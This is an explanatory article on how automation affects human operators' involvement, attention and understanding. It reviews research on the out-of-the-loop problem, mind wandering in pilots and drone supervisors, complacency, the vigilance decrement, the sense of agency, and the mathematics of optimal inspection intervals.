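# How automation affects operators' involvement, attention and understanding, and how the effects combine

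## What are the three effects, and why are they studied together?

When a machine takes over control of a process, a person usually stays responsible for it, as with a pilot using an autopilot, a driver in a car that steers itself, or a technician at a power plant console. Since the 1970s, researchers have compared people who supervise automation with people who control a process by hand. They report that those supervising automation tend to become less involved in the process, take in less of the relevant information, and understand less of what the system is doing. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) discuss these three effects together in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. They propose that mind wandering, the drift of thought away from the task, may help explain why people perform poorly when automation fails.

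An experiment from the following year shows what the job is like. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018), sixteen volunteers each watched a radar screen with a self-flying drone at its centre. About every 45 seconds, a cluster of one to five obstacles appeared, one of them in the drone's path, and the autopilot steered left or right around it. The volunteer clicked a button to acknowledge the turn, and clicked again when the drone turned back to its route. Sometimes the autopilot picked the wrong side and sent the drone towards another obstacle. The volunteer then had to notice and click a different button, which put the drone into an emergency descent. In the more reliable of two versions, the autopilot made 5 mistakes in 67 manoeuvres, and the first came at the 24th, after roughly seventeen minutes without an error.

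The volunteer here is the *operator*, the person responsible for a process that a machine controls wholly or in part. The work is *supervisory control*, which means watching an automated system and intervening when needed, instead of controlling the process by hand. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* quotes Lisanne Bainbridge's description of the operator's remaining tasks as "to monitor" or "to take over". A supervising operator is often slower than one in manual control to notice a failure, diagnose it and take over, and sometimes fails to do so at all. This is called the *out-of-the-loop problem*. The "loop" is probably the control loop of engineering, in which a controller senses the state of a system, acts on it and senses the result. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) traces one of the earliest uses of the phrase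 to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, where it meant only that a computer could direct the planes without the human controller.

A drone operator at a screen might experience the three effects as follows. When *involvement* falls, the flight starts to feel like someone else's job, because the operator no longer steers and nothing on the screen responds to their hands. *Sensory attention* is how far the operator samples and processes the sights and sounds that carry information about the process. When it weakens, the operator checks the surrounding obstacles less often, or looks at one without registering its position. When *comprehension* suffers, the operator sees the drone turn left but cannot tell whether it is avoiding an obstacle or returning to its route.

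### Situation awareness and the ways of losing it

Comprehension takes its meaning from the wider concept of *situation awareness*, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what comes next. Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, wrote questions for all three levels about a single traffic scene. They showed people a video of a ride in an automated car, froze it and asked who was in front of the car (a pedestrian, level 1), what made the situation worth attention (the pedestrian meant to cross, level 2), and what might need attention or intervention once the video resumed (the car might hit the pedestrian, level 3). A driver can notice the pedestrian and still miss what the pedestrian is about to do, but it is difficult to understand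 something one never perceived. These definitions therefore already link weaker attention to poorer comprehension, and experiments have to show how much of the loss in understanding that link explains.

*Mind wandering* can be related or unrelated to the task. In the examples Gouraud and colleagues gave their volunteers, thinking about one's own performance or the last obstacle is related, while thinking about one's last meal is not. Mind wandering can be deliberate or accidental, and *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* gives estimates of 25 to 50 per cent of waking hours. Researchers mostly detect it by interrupting people and asking. In the drone experiment, a question about the volunteer's attention appeared on a second display every two minutes on average. Definitions differ even within one team. The 2017 review counted only thoughts unrelated to the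 task, whereas the 2018 experiment recorded both kinds separately. An operator still brooding on a recent mistake would therefore be mind wandering by the second definition but not the first.

*Complacency* means checking automation less often than its real failure rate warrants. An operator who seldom checks a system that almost never fails may be using time sensibly, so infrequent checking alone does not show complacency. At the drone screen, a complacent operator would have stopped looking at the side towards which the drone is turning after 23 correct turns, just as the 24th is about to go wrong. Gouraud and colleagues trace this habit to too much trust in the system, but add that it can also be a strategy for getting the most done overall when someone has several tasks.

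The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in detecting rare signals over time on a monitoring task. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) traces its classic demonstration to 1943, when Norman Mackworth began investigating why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had observers watch a clock hand move against a blank background for two hours and report the rare occasions when it made a double jump. Their accuracy dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Mackworth's observers had no automation to trust, so a vigilance decrement can occur without complacency. Complacency can also occur without long hours on duty, since an operator who trusts a system too much can under-check it from the first minute.

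These lapses look alike from the outside. If the operator doesn't click and the 24th manoeuvre runs on towards a collision, the cause could be thoughts of dinner, a habit of not checking, or seventeen minutes of staring at a dull screen. Much of the research on this subject is an attempt to tell such explanations apart using other measures, such as eye movements, brain responses and questions about what the operator knows.

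### Two meanings of "decoupling"

Writers on automation and writers on mind wandering both use "decoupling" for a loss of involvement, but they mean different things by it.

In research on automation, *separation from control* means that operators no longer act themselves, and so lose the feedback their actions would bring, because a machine does the controlling. Gouraud and colleagues describe a shift in the operator's work. Instead of planning, deciding and choosing responses, operators scan displays and compare them with what they have learned to expect. Gouraud and colleagues connect this shift with a loss of manual skill, a weaker sense of being in control and a feeling of distance from the system. The design of the job imposes the separation, which lasts as long as the automation is running and is the same whether the operator is alert or drowsy.

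*Perceptual decoupling* is a temporary state in which attention turns to inner thoughts and the brain processes outside signals less. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2021), in *Mind Wandering Influences EEG Signal in Complex Multimodal Environments*, characterise it by weaker neural responses to outside events. The usual explanation is that mental resources are limited and that damping the input protects a train of thought from interruption. If so, mind wandering should not be the only cause, and *Effects of internally directed cognition on smooth pursuit eye movements* extends the idea to deliberate imagination. Kam and Handy (2013), in *The neurocognitive consequences of the wandering mind*, reviewed evidence that the damping affects cognitive and motor processing as well as the senses.

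Each kind of decoupling can occur without the other. In research cited by Gouraud and colleagues, drivers with full control of the car showed the weaker brain responses of a wandering mind during monotonous manual driving. Conversely, the volunteers at the drone screen had no steering to do, yet they acknowledged 98 to 99 per cent of the autopilot's manoeuvres. They had several seconds to click, so they may have had brief lapses, but the result shows that a person can be cut off from control and still follow events.

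### In, on and out of the loop

Similar confusion surrounds the loop itself. Merat and colleagues belonged to a working group of university researchers, government agencies and car makers from Europe, North America and Japan. They found at the outset that they disagreed among themselves about what "the loop" was. Some earlier authors had called drivers out of the loop as soon as the car did the steering, and others only when the drivers stopped paying attention. The group settled on a definition with two ingredients, physical control of the vehicle and monitoring of the driving situation:

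| | Driver monitors the situation | Driver does not monitor it |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver has physical control** | In the loop | Out of the loop |
| **Automation has physical control** | On the loop | Out of the loop |

The top right cell is surprising because it puts a driver out of the loop with no automation involved. This driver holds the wheel on a familiar road but has stopped following the traffic. A driver who gives up control but keeps monitoring moves only from "in" the loop to "on" it, and moves "out" only when monitoring fails. Merat and colleagues treat these states as regions of a continuum. For example, when a car steers itself but keeps pushing back through the wheel, the driver remains partly in the steering loop.

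In the 2021 study, Gouraud and colleagues use the phrase differently. They apply "out-of-the-loop situation" to any supervision of an automated control loop, and speak of a "performance problem" when the operator's ability to intervene suffers. They would therefore call an attentive drone operator out of the loop, whereas the definition for drivers would place that operator on the loop. The definition for drivers is also limited as a way to study how the effects combine, because monitoring, as Merat and colleagues mean it, requires a driver both to look at the situation and to understand how it will develop. Classifying a driver as "out of the loop" therefore doesn't show whether attention, comprehension or both failed.

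### What the 2017 review claimed

In their 2017 review, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian claimed that mind wandering and the out-of-the-loop problem both involve decoupling from the task, weaker sensory attention and poorer comprehension. They supported each similarity by comparing findings on automation with findings on mind wandering. For sensory attention, they cited air traffic controllers who were poor at detecting conflicts when they only watched recorded traffic, and volunteers whose brain rhythms suggested suppressed visual processing while their minds wandered. For comprehension, they cited operators who lost track of highly automated systems and readers who lost track of a text. They also outlined how one effect might lead to the next, through competition for working memory and through a cascade from shallow perception to poor understanding.

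This argument rests on parallels between two literatures, which limits how much it can show. The controllers and the volunteers were different people doing different tasks, and losing the thread of a story is not obviously the same failure as misjudging what an autopilot is doing. Fatigue or a telephone call would produce much the same symptoms, so shared symptoms do not show that two states are the same. The first of the three resemblances is the weakest. Gouraud and colleagues call the decoupling in mind wandering "the same phenomenon" as the operator's distance from an automated system, although one is a state of mind and the other a feature of the job. Experiments would still need to test whether separation from control makes perceptual decoupling more frequent.

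The review did include one piece of evidence linking automation to mind wandering. In a flight simulator study by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler, pilots were more prone to mind wandering at higher levels of automation when they had no interaction with the system. This finding doesn't show whether mind wandering reduced the pilots' perception or understanding of the flight.

The 2017 review is best read as a reasoned hypothesis about the link between complacency and mind wandering. It says that the link "remains unclear" and that its exact causal form had yet to be demonstrated, so the reviewers could not say whether complacency frees the mind to wander or wandering makes people complacent. In the 2018 paper they added that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet investigated perceptual decoupling in people supervising automation.

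Researchers had practical reasons to study the effects together. One common way to measure situation awareness is to stop a simulation, blank the displays and question the operator, which researchers can't do to a pilot in flight. If mind wandering accompanies the out-of-the-loop problem, its signs in the eyes or the brain might give warning before anything fails. The choice of remedy also depends on how the effects are related. If lower involvement causes the other two effects, giving operators more to do should restore attention and understanding as well. If the three merely occur in the same settings, each will need its own remedy.

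### What would show that the effects combine

First, the effects would have to occur in the same people at the same time, which averages from separate experiments cannot establish. The 2021 study is an example of a suitable test. Gouraud and colleagues added infrequent beeps to the drone task so that they could compare what a volunteer reported thinking with how strongly that volunteer's brain had responded to sound.

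For one effect to cause another, it would also have to come first, and the order can be mistaken. People who have just made a mistake may start thinking about it, and if they are asked about their attention at that moment, they will report that their mind was wandering. Mind wandering then appears to have caused the error, even though the error came first. Gouraud and colleagues considered this possibility for their own data. Even a reliable order would not prove causation, because an hour of monotony might make people's minds wander early and reduce their understanding later without either change causing the other.

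That is why it matters most whether changing one effect changes another. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the influence of disengagement from that of the vigilance decrement, which most studies leave mixed. Twelve volunteers monitored a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether its actions followed a rule. The wait between judgements varied from 8 to 92 seconds. The researchers reasoned that a long wait would reduce an operator's engagement, while vigilance would decline over the session. Because short and long waits occurred throughout the session, they could look for eye movements that changed with the length of the wait but not with the time elapsed. However, they directly controlled only the length of the wait, and assumed that a longer wait meant a less engaged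 operator.

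## How does automation separate operators from the process they supervise?

Automation makes operators wait longer, but the larger change is that they stop acting on the process. A pilot holding a heading by hand moves the stick, sees and feels how the aircraft responds, and corrects if it swings too far. The pilot also learns from each correction. If the nose moves less than expected, the pilot pushes harder next time and may start to suspect a crosswind or a fault. This cycle of acting, seeing the result, correcting and revising expectations runs continuously, and a pilot flying by hand can't skip it.

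Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection of Dynamic System Failures*, describe those expectations as the operator's internal model of how the system will respond to a given input. People controlling the system keep testing this model because they know exactly what they put in and can compare it with how the system responds.

When an autopilot takes over, the pilot no longer performs the first step, because the machine moves the controls. The second step is weakened. The pilot can still see the heading on the display, but it no longer shows the result of anything the pilot did, and Wickens and Kessel point out that someone watching an autopilot can't easily tell its corrections from outside disturbances. The autopilot also takes over the third step, so the pilot no longer feels the effort that would have revealed worsening conditions.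 An autopilot holding its heading against a strengthening crosswind can look much like one flying in calm air. Little then prompts the pilot to carry out the fourth step. A conscientious pilot can still predict what the autopilot will do next and check the prediction, but the job no longer forces anyone to do so.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied industrial process operators, wrote in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator to monitor and take over. She argued that automation makes operators worse at taking over, and that people are bad at the kind of monitoring it leaves them.

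Taking over requires skill, which comes from practice that operators no longer get. The lack of practice matters more because they usually have to step in after something has gone wrong, when the process is at its most difficult. They also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that in plants run by hand, operators would come into the control room a quarter of an hour or more before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called to an emergency does not have that time. Monitoring is also subject to the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge concluded that operators who rarely have to act need more training, despite the hope that automation would save on it.

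Her argument drew on what psychologists already knew about skill and vigilance, and she did not test how much skill operators lose or how fast. Some skills may also fade faster than others. *Retention of Manual Flying Skills* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reviews earlier research showing that occasional practice is enough to keep up a well-learned hand-eye skill, while cognitive skills need more frequent practice however well learned. On that evidence, a pilot who takes over after a long spell of automated flying may hold the aircraft steady without much trouble but struggle to work out where it is and what should happen next.

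### Controlling a system compared with watching it

Bainbridge's argument implies that people who control a system know it better than people who only watch it. Two earlier experiments had compared these roles, with opposite results. In Young's experiment, people had to notice sudden changes in how a system responded to its controls, and those who were only watching took two to five times as long as those in control. In Ephrath's experiment, which used simulated landings with failures that pushed the aircraft off its path, the people watching missed fewer failures and noticed them sooner than the people flying. Ephrath attributed this largely to the heavier workload of flying.

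Wickens and Kessel designed their experiment to find out which role was better and whether workload explained the disagreement. Five participants steered a cursor to follow a moving target on a screen in one condition and watched an autopilot steer it in the other. From time to time the *order* of the control changed abruptly, and the participants had to report each change when they noticed it. In a first-order system, the position of the stick sets the cursor's speed, while in a second-order system it sets the cursor's acceleration, which makes the cursor sluggish and likely to overshoot the target. In some runs the participants also did a second tracking task at one of two levels of difficulty. Because people can respond faster by accepting more mistakes, Wickens and Kessel analysed speed and accuracy together.

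The people in control detected the changes faster and were only slightly less accurate. The second task made detection worse in both roles, but the harder version made it no worse than the easier one did.

Wickens and Kessel had identified in advance why either the person steering or the person watching might detect faults better. The person steering has a more precise internal model and an additional source of information, *proprioception*, which is the body's sense of its own position and movement. When the cursor turns sluggish, they begin to push differently and can feel the difference. But if they adapt quickly and completely, the cursor stays on target and the screen looks normal, so they must detect the fault mainly by feel. Earlier research suggested that people are less sensitive to what they feel than to what they see, especially when the two conflict. A person watching an autopilot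 that doesn't adapt can still see the error on the screen.

To find out what the participants had relied on, Wickens and Kessel averaged the cursor's errors and the control movements around each change. They also examined the spread of detection times and used regression to look for predictors of those times. These analyses suggested that the advantage came from the extra bodily information produced as people adapted to the change. The evidence comes from only five people and is indirect, because nobody removed the feel of the stick to see whether the advantage disappeared.

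A later experiment by the same pair, with sixteen people, supports the result. This time the people in control were both faster and more accurate. People who had first learned the system by controlling it were also better at detecting failures when they later watched it, whereas learning by watching did not similarly help people who later controlled it. Watchers have no stick to feel, so this benefit must have come from what they had learned about the system's behaviour, and proprioception can't be the whole explanation. The finding also fits Bainbridge's warning that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience.

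The disagreement with Ephrath's result was not fully resolved. In the sixteen-person experiment, the second task hurt the people in control more than the watchers, as one would expect if workload can cancel the advantage of being in control. However, *Lessons Lost*, a review of research on failure detection, reports that Ephrath and Curry concluded in 1977 that a person's role affected detection independently of workload. The kind of failure probably matters too. The feel of the controls helps people detect a fault that changes how the system responds to them, but it would do little for the drone operator described earlier, who clicks buttons with a mouse and has to notice that the autopilot has turned towards an obstacle.

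### The sense of being the author of an action

People who are in control usually also feel that they are. Psychologists call this feeling of causing an action and its effects the *sense of agency*. *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes it from the sense that a movement is happening to one's own body. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield electrically stimulated the brains of conscious patients, producing complex movements that looked voluntary. The patients knew that their own arms were moving, but said that Penfield had pulled the movement out of them.

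Researchers disagree about how people arrive at this feeling. One view is that it comes with the act itself. Another, associated with the psychologist Daniel Wegner, is that people infer it from three cues: the thought came before the action, it matched the action, and nothing else could plausibly have caused the action. An autopilot weakens the third cue because it is another plausible cause. It can also weaken the first, if the aircraft turns before the pilot has thought of turning.

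Researchers can ask people how much in control they feel, but the answers depend on introspection and on how people like to see themselves. Judgements of time provide an indirect measure of this feeling, which is called the sense of agency. When people press a button voluntarily and a tone follows, they tend to judge the interval between the two as shorter than it is. This compression, called *intentional binding*, is weaker when the movement is involuntary. Experimenters can therefore estimate agency by asking only how many milliseconds seemed to pass. For the same real interval, a longer judged interval indicates a weaker sense of agency.

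In a separate 2012 experiment, *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin, Le Blaye and Haggard used this measure with people supervising a simulated aircraft. Participants judged the time between actions and their effects under different autopilot settings. As the autopilot did more, they judged the intervals to be longer and rated themselves as less in control. The agreement between the two measures matters because each has its own weakness. People can give the ratings they think they ought to give, and their time judgements can change for reasons unrelated to agency, such as reduced attention to the clock or the event.

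In a smaller experiment in the 2012 review, participants guided a partly automated robot past obstacles in a video game, with 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the authority over its movements. They felt more in control when they had more authority, but also when they performed better. Delaying the robot's response to their commands from 400 to 1,000 milliseconds didn't affect this feeling, and neither did showing them what the automation was going to do. If good results create a feeling of control, an operator of a system that works well may not notice how little they contribute to the outcome.

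There is no direct evidence that people who feel less responsible for a flight let their minds wander from it. In 2021 Gouraud and colleagues wrote that they knew of no experiment on the relation between agency and mind wandering.

### How researchers sample thoughts

Evidence on whether automation makes minds wander comes mainly from *thought probes*, in which researchers interrupt people at work to ask what they are thinking about. In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) probed airline pilots in a simulator. Every two minutes, an experimenter sitting behind the pilot prompted the pilot, who answered 1 for the task at hand, 2 for other thoughts about the flight, such as planning ahead, or 3 for anything else, such as dinner or a holiday. In his thesis, *Mind wandering dynamic in automated environments*, Gouraud (2018) took his categories from the pilots' studies and added a fourth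 answer for outside distractions such as noise.

A probe can catch mind wandering that the person had not noticed until asked. But people may not want to admit to daydreaming, especially professional pilots with an experimenter behind them, and they may misunderstand the categories. In their 2021 experiment, Gouraud and colleagues discarded one volunteer's data partly because the volunteer had not fully understood the difference between related and unrelated thoughts. Researchers also cannot simply probe more often, because every question pulls attention back to the present. Gouraud still kept the method because, in 2018, models based on physiological signals did not yet detect mind wandering well enough to replace it.

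The two teams also categorized thoughts differently, so only their results for unrelated thoughts are roughly comparable. Casner and Schooler put planning in its own category. In Gouraud's study, thinking about the next obstacle counted as being on the task, not as a "related" thought.

### Does automation make minds wander?

Casner and Schooler tested 18 Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged about 11,000 flying hours. The pilots flew an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport that required them to cross one point at 16,000 feet and a later one at 6,000 feet and 250 knots. They could let the flight computer manage the descent, including calculating when to start it. For example, losing 23,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute takes eleven and a half minutes, so the descent must begin roughly 60 nautical miles before the first point. Or the pilots could make that estimate themselves, dial in each altitude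 and speed, and start each descent at the right moment. Even at this lower level of automation, the computer steered the aircraft from point to point.

Each pilot answered eight probes, which gave 144 answers in all. Casner and Schooler sorted them by the level of automation in use, by whether the pilot was on course to meet the altitude and speed restrictions, and by whether either pilot was operating the automation's controls at that moment:

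| Situation when probed | Task at hand | Other thoughts about the flight | Unrelated thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower automation (24 answers) | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Higher automation (120 answers) | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing a restriction (28 answers) | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting a restriction (116 answers) | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Hands on the automation (43 answers) | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Hands off (101 answers) | 24% | 52% | 25% |

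Unrelated thoughts were no more common at the higher level of automation, making up about a fifth of the answers at both levels. They were more common when pilots had nothing to do by hand and when the flight was going well. The stronger claim in the 2017 review, that the minds of pilots not interacting with the system wandered more at higher levels of automation, doesn't follow from these figures, because the comparison between interacting and not interacting combines both levels.

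The study was also a weak test of automation's effects. The pilots chose their own level of automation, and they may have taken on more of the work when they felt their attention slipping, or handed it over when the flight was easy. Only 24 answers came from the lower level, and five of those reported unrelated thoughts. Eight probes at two-minute intervals cover about sixteen minutes, which may be too short for monotony to have an effect.

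In *Influence of automation on mind wandering frequency in sustained attention*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) report a longer experiment that removed the pilots' choice. Seventeen volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA did the drone task manually on one day and with automation on another, in an order that varied between people. Each session had about 40 minutes of probed work. In the manual version, the system flagged an obstacle 13 seconds before impact, and the volunteer clicked to go left or right and clicked again to return to the route. In the automated version, the autopilot made both choices and the volunteer clicked to acknowledge each one.

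This design isolates the volunteer's influence on the flight unusually well. Volunteers clicked a similar number of times in both conditions, so any difference in results could not come simply from how much they clicked. The conditions differed in that a manual click decided where the drone went, while an acknowledgement had no effect. But manual control here meant choosing a direction, not the continuous steering that Wickens and Kessel studied, so the experiment provides little evidence about the loss of bodily feedback.

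With automation, unrelated thoughts made up 32 per cent of answers in the first ten minutes, 36 per cent in the second, 64 per cent in the third and 62 per cent in the fourth. Gouraud and colleagues therefore place the rise at about 20 minutes. In the manual sessions, the share of unrelated thoughts did not change significantly over time. They found a significant effect of automation (*p* = .003) and a significant interaction between automation and time (*p* = .003), meaning that the change over time differed between the two conditions. Gouraud's thesis analyses the same experiment with a different statistical model and also finds a significant effect of automation (*p* < .001).

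The team's 2021 paper seems to contradict this, but most likely by mistake. It describes an earlier experiment as "without significant differences" in mind wandering between a manual and an automated condition, but cites the 2018 experiment on reliability, in which an autopilot flew the drone in both conditions. The manual-versus-automated comparison was a separate experiment, and both published accounts of it report a significant difference.

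It is less certain how far the result extends, because the manual-versus-automated comparison rests on seventeen people from one laboratory. *A Preliminary Study on the Influence of Automation over Mind Wandering Frequency* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a preliminary run with six men that showed much the same pattern, with a clear gap between conditions only in the second half. But those six may be among the later seventeen, so the run can't count as an independent replication. Unrelated thoughts also rose over time in the team's reliability experiment, but in the 2021 brain-recording experiment they peaked in the second quarter and then fell.

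The cause of the rise is also unclear. Time alone can't explain it, because both sessions were equally long. Workload is harder to rule out. Gouraud and colleagues argue that a change in workload can't explain the rise because volunteers rated mental demand low in both sessions, at 4.8 on a 20-point scale for the automated one and 8.2 for the manual one. But they collected the ratings only at the end, so nobody knows whether the automated task came to feel easier during the session.

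They offer two other explanations. One is complacency. The autopilot made no mistakes for most of the session, so the volunteers may have learned that it worked well without them. The other is a loss of agency, since people who only acknowledge a machine's decisions may stop caring about the outcome. The autopilot made its single error at the end of the third block, yet unrelated thoughts stayed at 62 per cent in the fourth. This counts a little against complacency, though one mistake may have been too few to shake the volunteers' trust.

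### Where the freed attention goes

Airlines and manufacturers have long promoted cockpit automation as a way to free pilots from routine control so they can think ahead. Casner and Schooler's comparison of the two levels supports this claim. When the computer managed the descent, thoughts about the task at hand fell from 50 to 27 per cent and other thoughts about the flight rose from 29 to 56 per cent, so pilots seem to have shifted their attention from the immediate task to the rest of the flight.

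The other comparisons are less encouraging. When pilots took their hands off the automation, the share of wider thoughts about the flight rose only from 51 to 52 per cent, while unrelated thoughts rose from 2 to 25 per cent. When the flight was going well, unrelated thoughts were three times as common as when it was going badly, and the rise in wider thoughts about the flight was not statistically significant. These wider thoughts were also not all useful planning. They included thinking about what to enter into the flight computer next, and Casner and Schooler suggest that such thoughts may often have been about struggling to make the automation do what the pilot wanted.

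They also consider a more favourable reading of the unrelated thoughts. The pilots' minds rarely wandered while they were busy or in difficulty, which suggests that they could judge when it was safe to think about something else. Thinking about one's own life during a quiet stretch may have benefits, and a pilot who notices their mind wandering can return their attention to the flight. But the probes did not ask whether the pilots knew their minds had wandered, and the study did not test what they knew about the flight at those moments.

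Gouraud's volunteers drifted far more once the session was under way, but this doesn't show that they were less disciplined than pilots. In a questionnaire for his thesis, Gouraud found no obvious difference in how much pilots and non-pilots generally mind wandered, although the sample was small. The tasks also gave people different things to think about. A pilot descending into New York can usefully consider the next clearance or the coming approach. The drone task had no weather, fuel or arrival to plan for, and the obstacles came one cluster at a time. Automation can free attention for planning only if the operator still has something to plan. Casner and Schooler expected pilots to drift more on long, quiet flights than on the short, demanding arrival they studied.

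## What happens to operators' attention to the signals that matter?

Operators whose thoughts stay on the job can still miss the signal that matters. They may not look at the instrument that shows it, they may look but process what they see too weakly for it to register, or they may be busy with a different part of the job. Gouraud and colleagues describe an example of the last case, in which an Eastern Airlines L-1011 crashed in clear weather while its crew concentrated on an indicator light. The crew did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending.

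Eye tracking can show that a pilot never looked at the altimeter, but if the pilot looked at it and took nothing in, the recording may seem normal. Eye movements can still show some of the difference. *Vigilant Air Traffic Control* (Li and Li) sorts the warnings that air traffic controllers miss into ordinary blindness (missing the warning altogether), looking without seeing, and misinterpretation. In *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, Li, Li and Lyu (2025) used eye movements to tell four kinds of outcome apart. Their best classifier reached 80 per cent precision, so roughly one in five of its labels was wrong. They also found that continuous warnings made controllers less aware of the warnings themselves but better at projecting what would happen next.

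### The 1993 complacency experiments

The classic evidence on missed automation failures comes from people who had other tasks to do. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with forty people, who worked on a simple computer flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. The participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

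The routine's reliability was the percentage of malfunctions it detected. This stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of the routine's failures than those with alternating reliability. For comparison, Gouraud and colleagues report that people who monitored by hand detected over 70 per cent of malfunctions.

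When system monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference. They could evidently read the display and recognise a failure. If monotony alone had caused the missed failures, people with nothing else to do should have missed at least as many. It seems more likely that the tracking and fuel tasks drew attention away from gauges that the automation appeared to be monitoring. But detection rates can't show whether people stopped looking at the gauges or looked without registering what they saw.

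The timing resembles the rise in unrelated thoughts that Gouraud's team found after about 20 minutes of automated drone flight. But nobody asked the 1993 participants what they were thinking about, and they also had two manual tasks, tracking and fuel management. Their attention could have gone entirely to those tasks rather than to unrelated thoughts.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency affects experts, such as pilots, as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also links complacency to *automation bias*, in which people rely too heavily on an imperfect decision aid. They may fail to act because the aid gave no warning, or act wrongly because they followed its incorrect advice. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that attention plays a central part in both complacency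 and automation bias.

### How often should an operator look?

Eye movements provide some of the evidence about attention that detection rates don't. Gouraud and colleagues cite several studies, including work by Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman on air traffic controllers, in which operators looked less at the raw information when they had automation than when they worked manually. For a controller, the raw information is the radar picture, rather than a computer's prediction of whether two aircraft will conflict. Gouraud and colleagues also cite studies in which people using automation called up fewer of the readings they needed to check its diagnosis.

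In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to calling such behaviour complacent. In a passage that appears in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, they write that to use the label is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the fault may lie in the design of the system. Infrequent checking can be a sensible use of time, so a researcher who calls an operator complacent needs to know how often the operator should have looked.

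Engineers face the same question when they schedule inspections of machines, and they have worked out an answer for simple cases. Suppose that failures happen at random, that each one lasts until somebody looks, and that a look always reveals it. Let *M* be the average time to a failure, *c* the cost of one look, and *d* the cost of each minute that a failure goes unnoticed. If the operator looks every *T* minutes, a failure will go unnoticed for about *T*/2 minutes on average, at a cost of *dT*/2. The operator will also look about *M*/*T* times for each failure, at a cost of *cM*/*T*. Looking more often reduces the first cost and raises the second. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives the approximate rule in *Inspection Policies*, a chapter on the mathematics of maintenance:

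*T* = √(2*cM*/*d*)

If a display shows a failure once every 50 minutes on average, and avoiding a minute of unnoticed failure is worth four looks, the best interval between looks is √(2 × 50/4), or 5 minutes. If the automation becomes four times as reliable, failing only once every 200 minutes, the ideal operator looks half as often, every 10 minutes.

Baker (1990), in *How Often Should a Machine be Inspected?*, solved a related problem exactly, for a factory machine that earns $1,000 a day until it fails. A repair costs $5,000 and an inspection $100. If the chance of failure is 1 in 100 each day, the best interval between inspections is 4.66 days. If the chance doubles to 1 in 50, the best interval is 3.41 days, only about a quarter shorter.

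In Baker's example, the more reliable machine earns $906 a day under the best inspection schedule. Inspecting it every ten days, less than half as often as is best, reduces this to $894. Inspecting it daily, which is much too often, reduces it further, to $845.

Gouraud and colleagues mention aircraft systems that fail once every 10 million hours. Under the rule, with the costs from the display example, the operator would look about once every twelve days, which nobody would accept in a cockpit. That is too long because an unnoticed failure in flight can cost far more than four looks. If it cost a million times as much, the best interval would be about 17 minutes. Any claim that an operator looks too rarely therefore depends on a judgement about how bad a missed failure would be, and researchers seldom have a precise figure for that.

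Some failures are also visible only briefly. If a warning shows for 30 seconds and the operator looks every five minutes, the operator will see about one warning in ten. Looking more often would catch more, but the operator would still miss some if the looks were more than 30 seconds apart. An operator who samples sensibly can therefore miss failures, so a missed failure alone is poor evidence of complacency.

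### Does the objection undo the 1993 result?

Moray and Inagaki's objection fits one part of the 1993 findings well. When monitoring was the only task, participants lost almost nothing by looking at the gauges, so it made sense to look constantly, however reliable the automation was. Adding the tracking and fuel management tasks gave them a reason to look less, because each look took attention away from those tasks.

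The advantage of alternating reliability is harder to explain in this way. For the alternating group, the automation switched between the same low and high levels of reliability that the constant groups experienced. If people in the alternating group had set their checking by the average failure rate, they should have detected about as many failures as the constant groups did on average, but they detected substantially more. Changing reliability may have given them a sensible reason to keep checking, because they needed to find out how reliable the automation was at the moment. But that would not show that the constant groups were checking often enough.

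*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a more direct test. The model rates the efficiency of different ways people can divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then finds the most efficient. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. In earlier experimental data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, by the model's measure, than people in other conditions. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

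This model need not agree with the inspection rule, in which the best interval depends on the failure rate, because the two can penalize different things. Reliability plays no part in an older theory of monitoring by John Senders. He proposed that an ideal observer following a fluctuating dial should look at it at least twice per cycle of its fastest fluctuation. The observer would then look about every six seconds at a pointer that fluctuates at up to 0.08 cycles per second, and more than once a second at one that reaches 0.64 cycles per second. An operator following this rule would look just as often however reliable the automation behind the dial was.

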